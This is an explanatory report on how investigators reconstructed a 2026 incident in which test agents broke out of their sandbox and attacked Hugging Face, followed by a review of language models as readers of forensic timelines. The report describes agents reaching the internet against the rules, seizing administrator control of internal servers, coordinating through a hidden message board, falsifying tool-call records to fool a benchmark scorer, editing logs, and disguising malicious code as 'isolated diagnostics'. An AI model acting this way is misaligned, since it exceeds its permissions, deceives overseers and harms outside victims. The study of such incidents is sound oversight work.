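On 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert that prompted the company's investigation. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, other agents had triggered it by attacking the company's own infrastructure, and those attacks had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

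While cleaning up, the responders preserved the files in the Organization 1 account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

These three matches differ in strength. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed, so two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same one. An unrelated intruder would be much less likely to also use the same storage account and leave a trace of OpenAI's server. Together, the matches linked the separate records, as a shared field would have linked those of the login server and the file server in the earlier example. The matches were available only because the responders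 had saved the files before removing them.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on OpenAI's August talk and dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. The later written report gives 17 July, which is probably the better date. The difference doesn't change the order of events. OpenAI's post of 21 July was more misleading, because it said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had detected the break-in at Hugging Face without outside help.

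OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders linked another alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after Artifactory failed under the load, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

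According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. So the records existed and some staff had read them correctly, but nobody with authority over the tests had put the observations together, and more logging would have done little to fix that.

Hugging Face and OpenAI might have saved several days by exchanging identifiers. Hugging Face's first disclosure described the intrusion but did not list the accounts or server names that the intruder had used. Such caution is reasonable, since a public list can warn an intruder or expose another victim. But if Hugging Face had sent a private list to the companies testing agents of this kind, OpenAI could have searched its own logs for those identifiers, and might have recognised its server's name at once if the list had included it.

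### Intrusions that came to light months later

The victim in the Hugging Face case noticed within days, but other agent activity in 2026 went unnoticed for much longer. On 9 September, Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more websites where agents had posted messages and shared data without permission. The week before, the collective had found such messages on an obscure German wiki. Its members were searching the web for traces, much as the Parse team did two days later.

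Fortune describes these agents as "seemingly" OpenAI's. The researchers had the posts but not the transcripts, and a public post doesn't identify the company whose agent wrote it. The article also wrongly dates the Hugging Face attack to August, when the main reports appeared, a month after the attack.

Website owners could also have noticed some of this in their own records, if they had known what to look for. Parse's team learned in September of attempted use in June. By then, a small company that kept its access logs for 30 days would have had no entries from June. If it had kept them for the 90 days that the Australian guidance suggests for contextual logs, its entries would have started on 13 June.

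## How METR and Redwood rebuilt times and tested their records

Wijk and colleagues studied the July intrusion and, unlike the Nightingale researchers, had transcripts as well as messages. But the transcripts didn't give the time of any single action, and at first nobody knew how much of the activity they covered. The three investigators worked on both problems during six days at OpenAI's offices, and they published their error rates.

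### What they had to work with

The first set of records came from the message board in Artifactory. On 20 July OpenAI copied about 20 million files and directories from the part of the service that the agents had used as a board. Some 1.2 million of these had names that began with "zz", the agents' usual way of marking a message. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also checked the remaining 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

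Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. An entry could hold only a short text, so agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators' software grouped the pieces, put them in order, decoded them and checked whether the result was a known type of file. It recovered 4,489 complete files and found 1,366 incomplete or damaged ones. This is much like carving, in which forensic examiners rebuild a deleted file from fragments on a disk. The board also contained about 63,000 ordinary messages.

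The second set was the 1,300 or so transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so AI agents did most of the reading and made some mistakes that the investigators took a while to catch. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times in between with the time and computing power available.

The order of actions within one transcript is usually clear without times. The investigators needed times to compare agents, for example to work out how many were attacking Hugging Face at noon on 11 July.

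### Estimating the time of an action

The method starts from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. It works roughly like this:

1. Find tool results that contain the current time, for example because the agent asked its computer for the date or a web server put the time in a fresh reply.
2. Discard doubtful ones. The program checked that each time came from the relevant tool call and its result, because a transcript can contain many other dates. It also dropped times that conflicted with the transcript's order or its start and end.
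3. Between two known times, spread the steps evenly. Each action or piece of reasoning counts as one step, however long it took.
4. Before the first known time or after the last, continue at the same pace only if at least four known times nearby fit a straight line well. Otherwise, use the transcript's approximate start or end time as the missing endpoint.

For the early part of a transcript, the investigators sometimes also used the time of the agent's first post on the board, if they could match it reliably. They also adjusted for container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state, but OpenAI redacted the details.

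Step 3 is linear interpolation:

estimated time = earlier known time + (time between the two known times × steps since the earlier one ÷ steps between the two)

Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260. That is 60 steps in 30 minutes, or an average of 30 seconds per step. Step 220 comes 20 steps after step 200, so its estimated time is 10:10.

Now suppose that one of those steps, a long scan before step 220, took 20 minutes and 10 seconds, and the other 59 took ten seconds each. The agent then reached step 220 at about 10:23, so the estimate is 13 minutes too early.

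The known times are equivalent to Vanini and colleagues' time anchors and carry the same risk that an outside time is out of date. But an ordinary computer clock drifts slowly, so a straight line between two anchors is usually a good guess unless somebody has reset the clock, while an agent's pace can change from one step to the next. The forensic method also corrects recorded times, whereas most actions here had none.

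The agents' misconduct made their runs easier to date, because they often learned the real time through internet access they weren't supposed to have. A run in which the sandbox blocked that access might leave fewer known times and be harder to date.

### How good the estimates were

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from the others and comparing the estimate with the hidden time. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% of estimates were within about a minute. About 99.8% were within five minutes, but roughly 280 were further off, the worst by about nine hours.

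These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, as the investigators acknowledge, because known times tend to come in clusters. Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00:05, 10:00:40 and 10:01:10. If the middle time is hidden, the estimate must still fall between the other two, so it can't be wrong by more than 35 seconds. Another agent might see the time at 10:01 and not again until 14:00. Estimates inside that gap could be very poor, but the test couldn't check them because the gap contains no known times. The test also included only times with another known time on each side, so it didn't measure errors near the start or end of a transcript.

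A second check partly deals with this. The investigators picked ten of their known times and ten actions that fell between known times, and asked OpenAI for the exact times of all twenty. The known times were right to within a few seconds, and the estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. For an arbitrary action, a few minutes is probably a better guide to the error than 12 seconds. Ten is a small sample, however. Even if as many as a quarter of all such estimates were off by more than a few minutes, finding none among ten would not be very surprising.

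This accuracy is enough to graph activity by the hour, but not to decide which of two agents did something first. If each estimate could be off by five minutes, then under Heinzl and Nissl's rule the order is certain only when the estimates are more than ten minutes apart. The investigators ran into this problem when they tried to find out which agent first falsified a tool-call record. One apparent case seemed to predate the message board. They think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the case wasn't a falsification.

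Messages show the order of events across agents more reliably than timestamps do, just as they do across machines whose clocks disagree. The investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

### How much was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected this early set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the outside sandbox. The set could therefore be missing an agent that had helped the others without using any of those terms. A forensic examiner who searches a disk for keywords takes the same risk, because the search finds only what the examiner already knew to look for.

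The investigators used the message board to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Complete transcripts would contain that action for every message.

In the early set of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Since the search would have missed some matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%. So the investigators had been studying the attack with about 70% of the relevant activity missing.

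OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the early set. This time it used a much simpler rule and took the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The investigators drew 100 messages from that week and repeated the test on the combined set:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Traced to the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Traced to an agent, but not to an exact action | 6 |
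| No writer found | 1 |

In most of the six cases the agent had posted the message after its transcript broke off, or during a period that a container reset had erased. (The detailed breakdown adds up to seven, so one of the counts must be off.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it, because many are missing a small part. Both conclusions are reasonable, but 100 messages is a fairly small sample. With 93 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 86% to 97%. For the agents, the sample alone supports a share of at least about 95%, which is slightly weaker than "well over 95%". A separate estimate that 3 to 4% of the activity was lost to resets is consistent with the sample.

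The gain matters most for negative findings. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though a few had briefly considered it. Suppose one agent had sent a warning, and the transcripts were as likely to contain it as to contain a post on the board. With the early set, the chance of having the record was about 0.3, so by the formula for missing records, finding no warning would lower the odds that one was sent by a factor of only 1.4. With the final set, the chance is about 0.93 and the factor is about 14. Both factors assume that the search would have recognised the warning, so the true factors are lower.

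Forensic examiners also compare two sources to find gaps, such as a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's running logs but not in its transcript. The random sample also makes it possible to estimate how large the gap is. Examiners can rarely make such an estimate because they seldom have a second source that recorded most of the same activity.

The test can't detect an agent that took part in the attack but never posted on the board, because all the messages it uses come from there. The rule that selected the transcripts could have left out the same agent. OpenAI estimates that the copied part of Artifactory held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through that service. Some agents also exchanged files elsewhere, for example through Hugging Face datasets, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic.

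### What the fuller set changed

Some of the investigators' early interpretations were wrong. They repeatedly saw "PHASEONE" in messages and reasoning, and took it for the first phase of a joint project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. They had therefore overlooked one of the most important participants.

After the second visit, METR and Redwood were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the fuller set, they could usually see who had written a message, who had read it and what each was doing at the time. This let them sort messages by project and work out how the large joint projects had developed. They produced all their published graphs from the final set, but carried over some findings from earlier visits without rerunning the analysis.

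The third visit also showed that some of the transcripts themselves were unreliable.

### False records inside the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool-call records that agents had deliberately falsified. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed the falsification. The search that found it also missed several cases the investigators knew of, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

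All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer and seem to have given little thought to human investigators. So the damage to the July record was probably slight. The discovery is still serious for anyone who reviews agent runs, because reviewers would normally check an agent's reasoning against its tool calls.

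An agent's transcript, like a suspicious timestamp on a laptop, can be checked against an independent record that should agree with it. A post on the board confirms that an agent wrote it, and Hugging Face's logs confirm that a command arrived. An action that stayed inside the sandbox may have left no record except the transcript. If the agent could have falsified that transcript, the evidence would be near C2 on Casey's scale, the level for a single source that isn't difficult to tamper with.

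Many agents also wanted to change existing entries. The investigators found no case in which an agent had succeeded by 13 July. Agents edited some logs they could access, but this didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI had recorded those separately.

The investigators couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered the board. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator rights on the group of servers that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators had no transcripts from after 13 July to check for tampering. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board much, since there was little reason to. They also argue that if agents had made large falsifications without leaving a trace, there would probably be moderately skilful ones too, and the investigators found none. That argument is fair, but it depends on searches that had already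 missed simpler cases.

An examiner who copies a disk computes its hash immediately so that anyone can later check whether the copy has changed. A hash of the board made on 20 July would not have revealed changes made on the 19th. Until a hash is made, the system that makes the records has to protect them. METR's *Updates* lists a 6 October post that argues for treating observability tools, the software that records what a system does, as security-critical infrastructure.

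### The terms of access

On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access it called for, which makes a useful yardstick:

| What METR called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
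| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July, and one from June |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind, limited to seven agreed questions. The questions did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry had worked.

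OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues state at the top that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outside readers cannot check this claim or the redacted adjustment for container resets.

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* stressed that OpenAI had dictated them, had limited the inquiry to one week and had let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman why the period was so short and whether the company had refused the investigators anything. He also asked whether they had received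 data on the agents' use of an abandoned German website.

Representative Casar had asked OpenAI for the logs themselves. OpenAI referred him to its own publications and to METR and Redwood's report, and he called this reply insufficient. His complaint shows the risk that a company may offer a limited outside review in place of the records.

Part of the answer is in the report. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Those dates are sensible limits for a study of the attack but poor ones for deciding whether the records were intact, since the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems afterwards.

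OpenAI also gave more access than it had first agreed to, having planned for a single two-day visit. On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with what they had because gathering the rest would take much longer. On 12 August it sent them its own estimate that they had data on only about 30% of the activity, and invited them back to analyse a fuller set. The completeness test seems to have helped by replacing a general worry about missing data with a number that OpenAI could check.

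Wijk and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote to the report that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls over drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR is funded by donations, and several AI companies give it access and tokens for its research.

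The footnote supports the critics on one point, since the report's tone and emphasis may be gentler than they would otherwise have been. But it gives little reason to doubt the counts and error rates, many of which are unflattering to the investigators themselves. The relationship with OpenAI also continued after publication. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of stress-testing.

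The objection about scope is harder to answer, and so is one that follows from Casar's request. Anyone who doubts an account of Jean's case can download the disk image and repeat the work. But OpenAI still holds the July transcripts, so nobody outside the company can draw another 100 messages and check whether 93 of them can be traced to an action.

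## Language models as readers of timelines, 2024 to 2026

Even if OpenAI released the July transcripts, no person could read them all. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one and more than 30 working years for the set. A model can read them far faster. By their last visit, Wijk and colleagues could send GPT-5.6 Sol up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the full 1.3 billion tokens would take a little over three minutes.

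Ordinary timelines were already too long for people to read in full before that. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat, describes investigators who sift through hundreds of millions of log records of hundreds of types, some of them unfamiliar, and sometimes spend weeks on a difficult case. Filters and rules reduce the number of rows, but only for activity that somebody anticipated. A language model can pick out a row that no rule covers and explain it in a sentence, but unlike a filter, it can also invent a row.

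### From rows to a summary

A model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, so most systems work in stages:

1. Turn each event into text and divide the timeline into chunks, which may be single events or blocks of many.
2. Choose which chunks the model will read. Some systems go through all of them, while others retrieve only those that resemble the investigator's question.
3. Have the model label or summarise what it reads.
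4. Merge the results into one account, often with another call to the model.

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If q is the embedding of the question and e that of an event, a common measure of their similarity is:

similarity = (q · e) ÷ (length of q × length of e)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they don't. The system passes the k most similar events to the model.

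Each stage can lose information. On Dana's laptop, a search for "signs of malicious software" might give a low score to the row "New process rates.exe", because nothing in its text sounds malicious. Reading every chunk avoids that problem, but if the download falls in one chunk and the start of the program in the next, the model never has both in its input at once. Overlapping chunks help when related events are minutes apart, but not when an intruder stole the password three weeks earlier. The merging stage works from summaries, so it can't restore a detail that a summary left out unless the summary points back to the original rows.

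### GenDFIR and the events it left out

In *Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag (2025) tested GenDFIR, an early system of this kind that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran it on six invented incidents of 8 to 30 events, each short enough for a person to read in a few minutes. They also set k, the number of events retrieved, to the total number of events, so the test barely exercised retrieval.

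They defined accuracy as the share of facts in the model's reports that were correct. Across the six reports, 107 of 112 facts were correct, or about 95.5%. But 32 of the 112 were general advice and background from the model's training, all of which they counted as correct. Of the 80 facts about the incidents, 75 were correct, or about 94%. One of the errors was a follow-up phishing email at 4:30 p.m. that didn't exist.

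The measure's main weakness is that it ignores omissions. One scenario, an attempt at unauthorised access, has 25 events in less than 23 minutes. Two of them record that somebody cleared the audit log. They are the only events marked critical in the log, and many investigators would start with them because intruders clear logs to hide what they did. GenDFIR's timeline lists 15 events and leaves out both of these, but the omission doesn't lower its accuracy score.

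Loumachi and colleagues also seem to have missed some errors. They record one incorrect fact for this scenario, but the report they print gives an afternoon end time for events that all happened before 3 a.m., and it mentions an event type, 4627, that isn't in the log. In another test, they asked GenDFIR for every event with the level "Warning" and scored its answer 25 out of 25. Four of the 25 have a different level, so the right answer was 21.

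The GenDFIR paper describes the system as a proof of concept and correctly says that people must check its output. However, a person who checked only the facts in the system's report would still not learn that logs had been cleared.

### Scores that compare wording

In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (2025), Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon set out to create a common test that other researchers could repeat, modelled on NIST's programme for testing forensic tools. They recorded everything a user did on a Windows 11 virtual machine, such as installing Firefox and reading a tutorial on SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. They then made a timeline with Plaso. The full timeline was too large for ChatGPT, so they gave GPT-4o about 2,000 lines.

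They scored its answers with BLEU and ROUGE, measures from research on machine translation and summarisation. BLEU is roughly the share of the model's word sequences that also appear in a reference answer, with a penalty for short answers. ROUGE works the other way round. Its simplest version is:

ROUGE-1 = words of the reference that appear in the answer ÷ words in the reference

These are the average scores, where 1 is the maximum:

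| Task | Without extra help | With extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Search for specific terms | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Find suspicious events | 0.127 | 0.984 |
| Summarise one type of event | 0.134 | 1.000 |
| Summarise all types of event | 0.106 | 0.775 |

The big improvements reflect the help ChatGPT was given more than its judgement. It was given a list of keywords to look for when identifying suspicious events, and a program based on Hargreaves and Patterson's rules for producing the summaries. Studiawan and colleagues had used the same program to produce the reference answers, which they then checked by hand. They acknowledge that the score of 1.000 therefore shows that ChatGPT could run the program.

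The low scores are also hard to interpret. Without the list, ChatGPT searched for words such as "delete", "wipe" and "malware". This was a reasonable first attempt, but it was unlikely to match the seven events the researchers had chosen. The score of 0.775 is low partly because ChatGPT gave the right events in a different order from the reference.

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a finding is true. Suppose the reference for Dana's laptop is "dana ran rates.exe at 10:05:21 after opening rates.zip", and an answer's score is the share of those eight space-separated words that it contains. An answer that replaces "after" with "before" reverses the order of events but still scores 7 out of 8, or 0.875. The answer "The user launched the downloaded program shortly after unpacking it" is consistent with the rows but scores only 0.125, because "after" is the only word it shares with the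 reference.

Studiawan and colleagues are adding a measure that compares meaning instead of exact words. That should help with the second answer but may not help much with the first, since the two sentences are about the same things. Scoring each finding separately would be more useful to an investigator, based on whether the event happened, whether the time and order are right, and which rows support it.

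They conclude that ChatGPT did worse than a human investigator with rules or search patterns. It also often failed on files of 10 megabytes or more. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to current ability, but the problem with the scores applies to any model.

### Larger tests on ordinary intrusions

Google's Sec-Gemini agent works on much larger timelines. It connects to Timesketch, where human analysts already search and annotate events, and looks for evidence of an intrusion without a predefined list of attack patterns. Analysts can inspect the agent's findings in a Timesketch panel.

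Kantchelian and colleagues tested the agent on 100 real compromised systems. They measured its precision (the share of the records it picked out that belonged to the attack) and its recall (the share of the attack's records that it picked out). Measuring recall would have exposed the log clearings that GenDFIR missed. The summary of the talk describes both precision and recall as high but gives no figures.

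A test on 100 real systems is far more demanding than one on six invented incidents, but nobody knows every relevant record on a real system. The reference list presumably came from human examiners, who are known to miss traces and disagree with one another. If the agent found a relevant record they had missed, the test could count it as a false alarm.

Two benchmarks from 2026 let researchers compare models on the same material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) has 25 incidents with 229 questions, covering network traffic, memory, malware, phishing and logs. It also has 135 alerts, some of them false. Of the 11 models it tested, recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than earlier ones, especially on complex tasks, but they still had a lot of room for improvement. Both came out in 2025, so newer models may do better.

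*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) introduces AuditBench, which has over 50 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines. Some contain only harmless activity, to test whether a model reports attacks that didn't happen. The four tasks range from sorting alerts to finding persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder keep access to a machine. The five models' performance and the kinds of errors they made varied with model size, data format, prompt and task. A security team therefore can't assume that a published score applies to its own setup, and should test again if it changes the prompt or the log format.

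### Correct answers that the records don't support

Agent logs add a difficulty because they contain the agent's own statements about what it relied on. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when the records support such a statement. Their logs came from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was using by identifier, such as "in-3".

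The researchers selected 64 actions, each with one value to trace, such as an account number. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three questions about each value:

1. Does it appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, the agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number, then sent money to that number and cited "in-3". A reader of the log can answer the second question by finding the number in the bill. To answer the third, the reader needs to know that "in-3" refers to the bill, which a binding table (a saved table that links identifiers to records) would show. If the table is missing, the correct answer is that there isn't enough evidence, even though the bill is an obvious guess.

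The first experiment varied whether the models received the agent's account of its actions and the original inputs. Adding the agent's account to the tool log didn't help them find the values. Luna's score on the second question fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. But the account gave them identifiers to guess about, and on the third question Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28.

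The second experiment kept the tool log and the agent's account, and either included or withheld the binding table. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could properly answer the third question without it. The models' answers in those 28 cases were as follows:

| Reader | Binding table | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
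| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Included | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Included | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made 26 assertions that it couldn't support, and 22 of them were correct. An investigator with the same records couldn't have told those 22 from the four that were wrong, though an ordinary accuracy test would have counted them as correct. Sonnet had answered the second question perfectly without the table, so a model that is very good at finding records may still be bad at recognising when one is missing.

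The table mainly supported answers the models were already giving. Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. The number that were right given the evidence it had, including cases where it correctly declined to answer, rose from 26 to 49.

These figures aren't error rates for real investigations, because the cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, the models answered once per condition, and no human investigators took part. The researchers also added Sonnet after they had Luna's results. The experiment still supports a conclusion from Wang and colleagues' survey that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A complete tool log wasn't enough here because it lacked the link between two records. Even with that link, a reviewer can tell from the log what the agent cited but not why it acted.

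### Two investigations with model readers

Hugging Face used models both to detect the July intrusion and to investigate it. A model sorted security alerts, and the combination of several signals revealed the break-in. To analyse the log of the intruders' actions, the company first tried leading models that other companies host, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

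Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters for cyber attacks, until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Most investigators can't expect that kind of help. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a model that runs on one's own machines before an incident, which is sensible for any company that would have to investigate an attack on its systems.

Hugging Face says the models reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours, when this work would usually take days. The claim is plausible, because a person reading one row a second would need about five hours just to read the 17,600 actions, and much longer to work out what each command did and how the actions fitted together. However, the company published no error rate and no comparison with a human reader. An error rate would be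 most useful for the decoys, because mistaking real damage for a decoy could leave an intruder with access.

Wijk and colleagues report much more about what went wrong. Their GPT-5.6 Sol agents often started large trees of further agents to share the work. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

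The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

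Deliberate deception would have been harder to detect. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed any. They also worried that reading about agents that had worked together might make the model more inclined to do the same.

The transcripts were also unusual evidence because many of the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer and expected a model to read what they wrote. Outside text in a log can also be a risk. Yun and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and that the document may later become evidence. A model that reads the log will then receive those instructions too.

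Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made. But they also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without models. The practical problem is therefore how to check a model's reading without repeating all of it.

### Ways to check a model's reading

A review could require every finding to cite the identifiers of the events behind it. Yun and colleagues tested a similar requirement, and their results support it only if the investigator also has the table that explains what the identifiers mean. Even with the full table, the two models got between 12 and 16 of the 64 answers about citations wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers got all 64 right, with or without the table, because it declined to answer when the link was missing.

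Investigators should therefore leave it to a program to confirm that the cited row exists, contains the account number and came before the transfer. The program can't determine whether "isolated diagnostics" was a lie, or find an event that the model never mentioned, such as the cleared logs in GenDFIR's test.

People can look for both false hits and missed cases by reading samples, but missed cases take far longer to find. Wijk and colleagues had models search all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. The search returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. Checking ten hits takes little time, but estimating how many cases the search missed would require reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Reading 100 of those would take 5,000 hours, at 50 hours per transcript. Even if none contained a case, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts still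 could, which is nearly 40 out of 1,300.

A random sample of short passages would take less work, but it works only for behaviour that a reader can recognise without the rest of the transcript. Investigators can also check whether a search finds all the cases they already know about. The search for falsified tool calls failed this test. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked their agents' work as far as they could, but didn't measure how many errors this caught.

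Repeating the analysis is easy and should expose errors that vary from run to run, but none of these studies measured the benefit. Yun and colleagues took one answer per condition, and GenDFIR generated one completion at a time. Repetition would probably expose fewer of the errors that a model makes consistently. When Yun and colleagues replaced the identifiers with random labels, Sonnet again made 26 unsupported assertions in the 28 cases.

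A different model might avoid some of those consistent errors. But without the binding table, Luna and Sonnet, which come from different companies, gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases where it happened to be correct. An investigator who took agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11 answers. There were no such cases with the table, which suggests that missing evidence can lead different models to the same guess.

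A model that had no part in the incident is still worth using because reviewers need not worry that it is covering for copies of itself, even if it makes just as many ordinary mistakes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which had no known part in the July attack, but chose it because the hosted models had blocked the company's requests. Neither Hugging Face nor Wijk and colleagues report giving the same records to models from two different companies and comparing the results.
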